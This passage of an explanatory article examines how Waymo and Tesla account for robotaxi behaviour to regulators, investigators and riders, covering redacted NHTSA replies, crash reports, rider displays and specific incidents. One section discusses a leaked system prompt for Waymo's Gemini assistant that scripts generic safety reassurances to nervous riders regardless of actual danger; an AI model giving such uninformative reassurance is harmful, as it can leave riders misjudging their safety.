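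| Complaints | From consumers and fleet operators; lawsuits | Also citations and letters from school districts and police | Also complaints from witnesses |

The change in the first row is an improvement because it lets NHTSA calculate a rate per encounter instead of per mile. The questions about delay also matter, because an agent who is responding to a scene from several seconds ago may give an answer that is no longer right.

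In June 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe how it searched its records for incidents, including which record systems and types of data it searched. The later school bus letter omits this useful request. Without that description, the agency cannot easily tell whether a low count reflects few incidents or an incomplete search.

### A reply with no answers in it

NHTSA instructs companies to repeat each question above its answer. The public copy of Waymo's reply about the Santa Monica collision has many pages where only the questions are readable, because Waymo redacted its answers as confidential business information. The public can't read how Waymo maps school zones, how its cars detect children and groups of children, what simulations it has run, or how it explains the car's decisions.

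Matthew Schwall, Waymo's senior director of safety, signed the reply. He was also the lead author of the company's 2020 paper on its collisions around Phoenix. That paper described Waymo's simulation method and gave details of the most severe events, so the company evidently can publish this kind of material when it chooses to.

NHTSA receives the redacted answers in full. A company that wants confidentiality sends the agency a full version, a redacted version for the public, a letter justifying its claim and a signed certificate. It is supposed to redact only the information it claims is confidential, though it may claim whole pages. NHTSA's chief counsel reviews the claim and can require a fuller public version, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*.

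In the meantime, the company's confidentiality claim largely determines what the public sees. When Tesla labeled all its answers about its Texas robotaxi service confidential in 2025, NHTSA told Reuters that federal law "restricts" the agency's ability to release such material, as Shepardson reported. The legal standard also favors companies. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, information generally stays out of public records if the business that supplied it keeps it private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private. The business does not have to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm.

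Tesla has made even broader confidentiality claims than Waymo. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported in November that NHTSA had sent Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab, its robotaxi, and that the public version of the reply contained no information. UA.News adds that the only substantial document left in the public file was a 30-page guide for emergency responders. Tesla also requested confidentiality for data on 22 incidents from its federal crash reports (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025).

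The agency can also redact its own documents. When NHTSA opened its November 2026 query into the school bus remedy, it wrote that a majority of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, but it marked both the total and the count from Waymo as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The public summary lists eight citations from the Austin school district, although the district documented 19 violations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the majority was, for example, 11 incidents out of 20 or 90 out of 100.

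### Is the secrecy justified?

In 2022, after someone filed a public records request for Waymo's application to operate driverless cars in California, Waymo sued the DMV to keep parts of it private. Those parts covered how its cars handle certain emergencies, steep hills and tight curves, and what happens when a car tries to go somewhere it isn't meant to drive. Waymo argued that these were trade secrets and that releasing them would put it at a competitive disadvantage. The court ruled in its favor the following month, as Hawkins reported in The Verge.

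The argument is reasonable for that kind of material, because Waymo had spent years finding out which situations confuse its cars, and a rival could save a lot of time by reading the list. Zafar reports in *Tesla Says Confidential Robotaxi Information Could “Smear” Its “Brand”* that Tesla also cited competitive harm, but worried too that people could use the information to damage its brand. This second reason is less convincing, because almost any evidence of a defect could damage a brand, so it would justify hiding what the public most needs to know.

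NHTSA receives the companies' full answers, so critics are mostly wrong when they complain, as they often do, that redactions stop regulators from judging whether the cars are safe. A better objection is that redactions stop anyone else from checking how NHTSA interprets those answers. The agency relies heavily on outsiders to find incidents it has missed, and those people might also find flaws in the companies' explanations. In NHTSA's May 2024 letter, 11 of the 31 incidents came from posts on Reddit, X, YouTube and Instagram. The school bus investigation began with a media report.

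The competitive argument is also much weaker for some answers than for others. A detailed description of how the software recognizes children could help a rival, but the number of times Waymo's cars passed a stopped school bus probably would not. A paragraph on why a particular car drove on would fall somewhere in between. The NTSB published far more than that about Uber's software after the Tempe crash, although Uber had already changed much of the software by then, which probably made publication less harmful to the company.

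Waymo's own publicity makes its redactions harder to defend. Five days after the Santa Monica collision, it announced its car's impact speed and a higher one for a modeled human driver. It then redacted its answers to NHTSA's questions about the collision's causes and simulations. The two speeds reveal nothing about Waymo's design, but if a company can publish a simulation's result when it is flattering, the result itself is not a trade secret. Outsiders also can't know whether less flattering runs exist.

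### Who can check the operator's account?

Companies must also answer to other bodies and file other kinds of reports. In every case, the operator or manufacturer keeps the full log, and nobody else can normally re-run the original software in the original scene. The reporting arrangements differ in how much of the log outsiders can obtain and who can then check the explanation.

| Route | What outsiders can obtain from the log | Who can check the account |
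|---|---|---|
| NHTSA information request | Whatever NHTSA requests | NHTSA; the public only for unredacted answers |
| Federal crash report | A summary of events | Anyone with other evidence of the crash, but only for what happened |
| Recall report | A description of the defect | Anyone, by watching whether the behavior returns |
| NTSB investigation | Any data that NTSB needs | NTSB and the other parties; later, anyone who reads the report |
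| California DMV | Crash reports, and data the DMV demands | The DMV, which can withhold a permit until it is satisfied |
| Senate inquiry | Whatever the company volunteers | Anyone, by comparing companies' replies |
| UK inspectors | Any data the inspectors demand | The inspectors; readers of any report they publish |
| UN and EU rules | A list of time-stamped events | Mainly the authorities that approve vehicles |

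The public has so far seen more of Waymo's reasoning in its recall reports than in its answers to NHTSA. For example, the school bus recall report that NHTSA published includes the kind of design information that Waymo redacted elsewhere. But a company files a recall report, which must describe the safety defect publicly, only after deciding that there is a defect. The public may never get a comparable account of an incident that does not lead to a recall.

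Even the police can have trouble getting video. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) found that most hit-and-runs involving Waymo cars in the Phoenix area go unsolved, and that officers had repeatedly requested footage that never arrived. The footage could well have helped Waymo, since a human driver had fled in these cases. Waymo told the outlet that it generally requires a warrant or court order, citing privacy, which is a sensible rule for cars that film everyone they pass.

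### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The current version, in effect since June 2025, gives them five days to report the more serious ones. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened and filed the required report five days later.

NHTSA updates the public data every month, after removing personal details and what companies claim are business secrets. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* summarizes a May 2026 notice in which the agency estimated that each report takes about two hours to prepare. The agency expected companies to spend a total of 19,208 hours a year complying with the streamlined order, down from 31,319. An engineer can describe a crash in two hours, but could hardly find out in that time why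 the software acted as it did.

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a crash narrative from Atlanta in September 2026. At 3:46 a.m., a Waymo car was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane when another car moved into the lane and hit it from behind. A passenger in the Waymo car reported a moderate injury. The narrative omits the exact date and street names but is otherwise clear, and few readers would need a further explanation of why the software waited at a red light.

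Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* includes a narrative from Austin in May 2026 in which a Waymo car approached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. The car stopped, and "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection", where it and another car collided. To judge the Waymo car's decision, a reader would need to know whether an officer had waved it through and whether its software had recognized the officers at all, but the narrative leaves out both.

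This may be the May 8 collision that led to Waymo's November recall over officers directing traffic. If so, the public got the explanation half a year later, and only because Waymo decided the software had a defect.

Crash reports are much better for counting. Matthew Raifman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used government data to build a public dashboard of robotaxi crashes in California. The Los Angeles Times used the dashboard to find that Waymo had reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The Waymo car was stopped in 82 of those 186 crashes.

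In that last figure, "stopped" describes the car at the moment of impact. The category would include both a car waiting at a red light and one that had braked for no good reason and was then hit from behind, and telling them apart would require the log. The figure is probably still reassuring in many cases.

Waymo publishes some details that are missing from the federal data. In release notes for its safety data, Waymo (2025) mentions a download that includes the unredacted date, location and zip code of its crashes, and says it added these details for two cases where they were missing. Researchers can use them to match a crash to a police report or a nearby camera. Publishing them contributes to openness and shows that the company does not regard the place and time of a crash as secret.

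A more basic limit is that the order covers only crashes. Waymo doesn't have to report a car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone, however close the children were. NHTSA therefore uses its letters to ask separately about incidents that companies don't have to report under the order.

### NTSB and its parties

NTSB makes the operator a participant in the investigation. Companies and agencies with relevant technical knowledge can become "parties", whose specialists help NTSB's staff collect and interpret the facts. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part. The parties can propose findings, but NTSB's staff do the analysis, and its board members vote on the probable cause.

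This arrangement gives investigators access to the people who understand the software, but it also makes investigators depend on them. In the Tempe investigation, for example, NTSB depended on Uber's playback. The arrangement works best when another party has independent evidence. In the Austin school bus case, NTSB lists Waymo and the school district as parties, and the district's buses carry cameras. If Waymo's rendering showed a stop arm extending a second later than it did, the district's video could reveal the error.

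Parties also agree not to release information from the investigation without NTSB's approval. In 2018, NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company had published details about it. The rule stops a company from publishing its version first, using evidence that nobody else can see. But the public may also wait a long time for any account of the cause. NTSB released its preliminary facts about Santa Monica on March 3, 39 days after the collision, but the final report on Tempe took 20 months.

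The NTSB cannot order a recall or suspend a permit. Its influence comes mostly from publishing its reasoning and much of the evidence, so that other experts can challenge its conclusions. None of the other US routes regularly makes both the reasoning and this much evidence public.

### California's rules

California requires driverless cars to record sensor data from before a collision. The data must be read-only, and the company must keep it for three years. These rules make the evidence harder to alter or lose, but they do not make it public.

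Companies also have to send the DMV a report within ten days of a collision, and the DMV posts these reports online. In one from December 2024, Waymo describes one of its cars waiting at a red light on Bundy Drive in Los Angeles. An oncoming SUV ran the light, hit another car, narrowly missed a pedestrian and then struck the front of the Waymo car. The test driver had switched to manual mode "immediately before" the impact, so Waymo reported that the automated driving system was not engaged.

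That statement is accurate, but anyone relying on it alone would misunderstand the event, because the ADS had been in control until the last moment. This didn't matter here, since the car was stopped and boxed in by other vehicles. If the car had been moving, the ADS's decisions just before the switch might have been the most important part of the explanation. The short narrative at least makes the sequence clear.

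California updated its rules in spring 2026. The DMV's drafts had called for more reports on events other than crashes, including system failures, hard braking and cars that become stuck in the road. Such reports could reveal patterns before anyone gets hurt. Since July 2026, a separate state law has allowed police to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must send each notice to the DMV within 72 hours. Before the law took effect, police could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it, and many violations left no official record outside the company.

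The DMV can also meet with a company privately, as it did with Cruise. According to KQED, the DMV and the California Highway Patrol met with Waymo to review the Santa Monica collision. A meeting is faster than a written request, but the Cruise briefings showed that serious problems can follow when nobody keeps an agreed record of what the company showed and explained. The DMV's strongest power is over permits, which it can restrict without proving a company's explanation wrong, as it did after the freeway incidents in November.

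### The Senate inquiry

Senator Markey's inquiry into remote assistance had less legal force than any other US way of getting information from companies, because a senator acting alone cannot compel a company to reply. The companies withheld some of what he asked for.

Even so, the inquiry produced information that the public could not get from NHTSA, such as how many agents Waymo has on duty. Markey questioned all seven companies and published the results, so readers could also compare their practices. But the replies are of little use for understanding an individual event. The wrong answer an agent gave in Austin became public through NTSB, which could get the record of the exchange.

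### Britain, the EU and the UN

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the work much as it is divided between NHTSA and NTSB in the United States. A company that wants approval for a self-driving vehicle must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and regulators can demand information from the company for as long as the vehicle is in use. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, and senior managers can also be liable. NHTSA's daily penalties fall on the company, so the British law gives the people who approve an explanation a stronger personal reason to make sure it is accurate.

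The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future harm, without assigning blame. They can demand evidence from the company, including data. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how much the inspectors will publish or whether they will ask companies to re-run scenarios.

UN rules for automated lane keeping on highways instead standardize a small record. The car must record when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency maneuver, detects a collision or has a serious failure. EU rules from 2022 for fully automated vehicles require a similar record, and manufacturers must report safety problems to the authorities that approved the vehicle.

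An investigator could tell from such a record that a car began an emergency maneuver two seconds before an impact, but not what the car was trying to avoid. The list doesn't include labels, predicted paths or rejected plans. But every manufacturer has to record the same events, so authorities can compare systems without learning each company's format.

The UN has also been working on a broader regulation for automated driving. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group, argued in its comments on the regulation that differences between countries' rules raise costs and delay deployment. Common rules could also help investigators if they covered the intermediate outputs that matter most for explaining a decision. Such a requirement would be difficult to agree on, because a company whose model passes embeddings between its parts may have few readable outputs to record.

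## What are riders told during and after a trip?

NHTSA gives a company weeks to explain a driving decision, but a rider whose car has just stopped in the middle of an intersection wants to know within seconds whether something is wrong and whether to get out. The rider can check a screen, call a support line or, in some cars, ask a voice assistant.

### What the screen shows

Waymo described the basic design of its rider display in 2019, soon after it began charging for rides around Phoenix. If the car stops for longer than usual, the rider can see a simplified picture of what the sensors are detecting, with a short message such as "yielding to pedestrians". Waymo presented this message as an explicit explanation of what the car is doing and why it has stopped.

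Ryan Powell, who led the design work, explained the display in Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*. A green line marks the car's planned path. Other vehicles appear as flat blue rectangles, and buildings are dim so that they don't distract riders. The display draws pedestrians and cyclists from lidar points because riders liked seeing arms and legs move. It underlines pedestrians in white and cyclists in blue to show that the system can tell them apart.

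The designers originally drew other vehicles from lidar points too. But lidar detects only the surfaces facing the robotaxi, so these vehicles looked half-finished, "almost like an error". Powell's team worried that riders would doubt the technology, and switched to rectangles. The earlier drawings were arguably more informative, since they showed which surfaces the lidar had measured. Rectangles are much easier to read, but they may look equally solid whether the software has a good or poor view of a vehicle.

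The result resembles a composite rendering with less information, since Powell's description includes no predictions or speeds for other road users. A rider has good reason to worry if a man is standing in the crosswalk and the screen shows nobody there. But if the screen does show him, the rider can't tell whether the software expects him to walk or wait.

The message leaves out more than the picture does. "Yielding to pedestrians" gives one factor, although the car might also be waiting for a cyclist or for an answer from remote assistance. Waymo does not explain how the software selects the message. The software might base it on whichever object limited the planned path, or it might follow a simple rule and display the message whenever the car is stopped with a pedestrian in front of it. That rule would usually be right, because a pedestrian usually is the reason for such a stop. It would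 be most likely to fail when the car stops for an unusual reason, which is when a rider most needs the explanation.

Waymo uses sound more sparingly. Powell gave the example of a car that brakes suddenly for something the passenger can't see. Riders can turn on the Assistive Audio setting for more spoken information, including why the car is yielding. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains the passenger safety plan it filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, recommends the setting particularly for people with vision disabilities.

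People outside the car are sometimes told more clearly than riders what it will do next. During an interruption, Waymo's staff can play messages through the external speakers, such as "I'm planning to move but need more space," which a passenger in a stopped car would probably want to know too.

### What the newer screens may leave out

Waymo redesigned the display for the Ojai, its newer electric vehicle. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* describes three screens whose contents depend on which seats are occupied. A rider alone in the right rear seat gets the full controls, while the other screens may show a simple trip status or a media player. A "Calm Mode" dims the rider's screen and shows very little trip information.

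The announcement mentions neither the sensor picture nor the messages about why the car has stopped, though both may still be there. Waymo's safety plan from January covers the Ojai as well as the older Jaguar, but the notifications it lists are things like arrival time, destination details and instructions for an interrupted trip. Waymo's public descriptions therefore don't show whether Ojai riders still see messages such as "yielding to pedestrians".

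A simpler screen makes sense for regular riders, who may have stopped looking at the sensor display, but it makes it harder for someone who looks up after a hard stop to work out what happened.

### An assistant that doesn't know why the car braked

In July 2026, Waymo introduced a beta version of an in-car assistant based on Google's Gemini. After pressing an icon, riders can ask it to change the temperature, recommend a coffee shop, give information about the journey or have the car pull over. Waymo says the assistant has no other control over the car's movement or route. It operates independently of the Waymo Driver and has no access to real-time driving data.

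Without those data, the assistant can't determine why the car has just braked. It could still give a believable answer, since a language model can list many reasons why cars brake, but the answer would be a guess.

Earlier instructions for an unreleased version of the assistant dealt with this problem by forbidding it to explain, confirm, deny or comment on the car's real-time actions or any specific driving event. The assistant was supposed to decline politely, make a general statement about safety, and send riders with complaints to the feedback form in the app. Jane Manchun Wong found the instructions, which run to over 1,200 lines, in the code of Waymo's mobile app and published much of the text in December 2025 in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt* (Wong, 2025).

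These rules may not apply to the released assistant. A Waymo spokesperson said at the time that the features the company was testing might or might not reach riders. At least one behavior has changed since the December version, which could not stop the car and sent riders to a button on the screen. The released version accepts a spoken request to pull over.

There is a good case for such a rule. An assistant with no driving data would have to invent an explanation for the car's actions, and the same instructions told it not to invent an answer when data were missing. If it falsely told a rider that the car had braked for a dog, the rider might repeat this to the police or an insurer as though it came from the car's data. Waymo would also have its own interest in silence, because a careless statement just after a crash could be used against the company in court.

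The drawback for riders is clearest in the instructions for responding to nervous ones. If a rider said "That seems close", the assistant was supposed to acknowledge the feeling and reply that the car is designed to keep a safe distance from everything around it. The rider would get the same reply whether a truck was moving safely away or about to hit the car, so it might calm them but wouldn't tell them whether they were in danger.

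The instructions also gave four approved replies to questions about driving mistakes and incidents. In two, the assistant admits that it can't discuss the event, and in the other two it says only that safety is a priority. It would be more useful for the assistant to say that it has no driving data, that the screen shows some of what the car has detected, and that a support agent can look at the trip. This would avoid inventing a reason and still help the rider find out more.

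### Does an explanation help, or only reassure?

Experiments suggest that the content and timing of an explanation both matter. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo and colleagues had 64 people drive a simulator in which the car sometimes braked by itself. The car could announce the action ("The car is braking"), the reason ("Obstacle ahead") or both. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason. They drove most safely when they heard both, but they also had more negative feelings. Robotaxi passengers don't drive, so the longer message might make them uncomfortable without making the ride safer.

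In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested how the timing of a self-driving car's explanations affects riders. Each of 32 people rode in a simulator under four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterward, and the option to approve or reject the action. They trusted the car more when the explanation came first, but their anxiety did not differ. Robotaxis often have no time to announce the stops that alarm passengers most, because those stops are sudden.

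In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives with correct or incorrect explanations. Incorrect explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with the explanations. People also rated the car's driving lower, although it was identical. Errors had a stronger effect when they were more serious or the situation was more dangerous.

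That last study suggests that people treat an explanation as evidence of driving skill. If so, a fluent, plausible message might also make them too confident in a car that is driving badly, although the experiment did not test this.

Trust is also the wrong measure for a rider's safety. A good explanation should raise riders' confidence when the car is handling a situation well and lower it when it isn't. Researchers could test this by stopping a recorded drive just before a critical moment and asking passengers, with and without the display, whether the car is about to do something dangerous. If the display raised everyone's trust but didn't improve their answers, it would reassure passengers without helping them recognize danger.

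### Through a freeway work zone

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo car back to San Francisco on Highway 101 one night in May 2026. About five minutes into the trip, the car reached a construction zone, according to Johns (2026) in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*. Slade said the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, and he heard shouts of "Stop Waymo".

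Slade said the car was going 70 mph toward what looked like trucks. "No one was picking up," he told a television station, and he and his fiancée felt "completely helpless" because they couldn't jump into the driver's seat (The Washington Times, 2026). The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighborhood.

After the car stopped, a company representative called it. Slade told CBS, according to We Got This Covered, that the couple were asked whether they wanted to continue. He replied "absolutely not". They got out, and he took an Uber home.

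According to Waymo's safety plan, support agents typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers more than a mile in that time, so support could have answered as quickly as usual and still been too late to help. The screen and the app also have a "Pull over" button, which makes the car look for a safe place to stop. The news reports don't mention whether the couple pressed it, and there may have been no safe place to stop among the construction vehicles.

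Slade could already see the signs, lights and cones, so he needed a way to act on the danger, not a display to point it out. A message about the car's reasons might even have misled him. If his car had been avoiding another hazard, one of the two causes in Waymo's June recall, a message such as "moving over for a vehicle" would have given the car's real reason but sounded reassuring while it drove into a work zone.

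Waymo's explanation afterward was general. It suspended freeway rides that week and, in a statement quoted by SFist, cited "recent technical learnings" without naming an incident. The recall then gave its "and/or" cause for all the recalled cars, so Slade could not learn from it which failure had affected his ride. Waymo offered the couple three free rides worth up to $40 each. The press reports don't mention Waymo giving them a specific explanation, though it may have done so privately. By late June, Slade had used the service only once more.

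### When support is busy

A support line is likely to be slowest when many cars have the same problem. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, a rider named Riva sat in a stopped Waymo car while pedestrians crossed in front of it at a dark traffic signal. Fortune (2025) reported that he tried to reach support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked. Calls from other riders had overwhelmed the service. Riva, an engineer who works in artificial intelligence, guessed that the car couldn't handle so many people crossing. He may well have been right, but he couldn't reach anyone at Waymo to confirm it.

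Even when support answers, a rider may need advice more than an explanation. In ABC7 News' *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*, passengers describe a night when someone outside tried to cover their car's sensors. Waymo's staff spoke to them after they tapped "Support". The passengers could see why the car wasn't moving, but they wanted to know whether it was safe to get out.

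### Stopped on the trolley tracks

On November 16, 2026, a Waymo car backed through the crossing gates at a trolley station in San Diego's Little Italy, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). The car had stopped on the tracks as the gates came down, according to Mondo, a Bosnian news site relaying a report by the local station CBS8. Station security said that two passengers got out as soon as they saw the gates falling. The empty car then reversed, breaking a gate and its rear window. Nobody was hurt, and a Waymo employee later drove the car away.

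Neither report includes the passengers' account, so we don't know what their screen showed or whether they tried to contact support. Leaving the car was sensible in any case, because the gates were closing and whether a trolley was coming mattered much more than why the car had stopped.

The instructions Wong found show how hard it is to script an assistant for such a moment. A rider who asked "How do I get out?" would hear that pulling the inside door handle twice opens the door. A rider who asked to be let out while the car was stopped somewhere unplanned would hear about the "Pull over" button. On a railroad crossing, only the first answer would help. The instructions had a separate rule for emergencies, but it also sent riders to the buttons for pulling over and for support.

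According to Waymo's safety plan, the company designs its cars to avoid stopping on rail tracks, even in slow, heavy traffic, so something went wrong before the car reversed. The software might have misjudged the space beyond the crossing, or another vehicle might have blocked the car's way. It is also unclear who or what decided to reverse. The driving system could have made the decision alone or with advice from remote assistance. According to the plan, Waymo's event response agents can also move a car remotely for a very short distance at very low speed, in very limited circumstances such as getting it out of a freeway lane.

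Two days later, the Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the trolleys, was still looking into why it had happened. Waymo did not answer KPBS's questions about the event. It instead sent a statement saying that its service "continues to operate safely on surface streets" and gives over half a million rides a week. The statement does not explain the stop on the tracks.

Waymo had been much more forthcoming about a similar event in Austin that March, when an empty car stopped past the crossing arm but short of the tracks as a train went by. According to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*, Waymo said that the lights had only just begun to flash, and that the car could not have stopped before the arm without risking being hit from behind. Waymo also said that the car was more than 2.5 meters from the tracks, and that the company had stopped using routes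 with similar crossings while it did more testing.

Waymo's explanation states an actual cause, and parts of it can be checked. Video could show how far the car was from the tracks and when the lights began to flash. Without footage from the rear cameras, it would be harder to establish whether another vehicle was following closely enough to justify the choice. Waymo also cited over 300 similar crossings without a problem, but that offers limited reassurance because a large fleet could cross tracks that many times fairly quickly.

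The Austin car was empty and, according to Waymo, never in danger. The San Diego passengers needed an explanation more, and the public had not received one when the press reports appeared.

### How to get the footage or the logs

A rider who wants more than a general statement has to ask for records. Some ways to request them are open only to certain people, and only some can force Waymo to hand anything over.

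| Route | Who can use it | What it might produce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider support | Any rider | An answer, and a record of the complaint | Waymo decides what to disclose |
| Privacy request | Residents of California and other states with similar laws | Trip and account data, perhaps cabin video | The car's predictions and plans may not count as personal data |
| Insurance claim | Anyone with an injury or damage | Whatever Waymo or its insurer shares to settle the claim | An insurer usually can't compel disclosure without a lawsuit |
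| Police investigation | Officers | Video of the event | Waymo generally requires a warrant or court order |
| Court discovery | People who sue | Video, logs, internal analyses and testimony | Cost, delay and confidentiality orders |

Contacting support is the easiest step and is worth taking even if the answer is unhelpful. According to Waymo's safety plan, every contact creates a case record, which the company keeps under the utilities commission's rules. The record can later help show when a rider reported a problem and what they said. Agents also have live information about the trip and can pass a case on for further investigation, but Waymo does not promise in the plan that riders will learn the result.

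California's privacy law lets residents ask a company for the personal information it holds about them. The company generally has 45 days to respond and can extend this once. Waymo's cars have cameras in the cabin, so a rider could reasonably ask for video of themselves as well as their trip history. Audio recordings are less likely to exist. In the instructions Wong found, the assistant was supposed to tell riders that the cabin microphones are on only during support calls and conversations with the assistant. An injured pedestrian can also make a privacy request, but may have trouble proving that they are the person in the footage.

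An injured person's most urgent step is to ask Waymo in writing to preserve the evidence, giving the time, place and, if possible, the car's license plate. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has a legal duty to keep relevant records. California's three-year rule for sensor data applies only to collisions, so it wouldn't protect the records of a ride like Slade's. After such a ride, a phone video may be the only evidence the rider can be sure of keeping, though it can't show what the software detected or planned.

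Of these routes, only a lawsuit lets a private person compel Waymo to produce the intermediate outputs. The injured person's lawyers can demand the log and question the engineers who interpret it. They can also ask for a re-run of the scene with one factor removed, although a court might not order it. They would probably need an expert to interpret the results. Waymo could ask the judge to keep the material confidential, so the injured person's side might learn why the car acted as it did but be unable to tell anyone else. If the terms of service require a rider to arbitrate disputes, the rider usually has a narrower right to demand documents. A pedestrian who never agreed to those terms could normally go to court.
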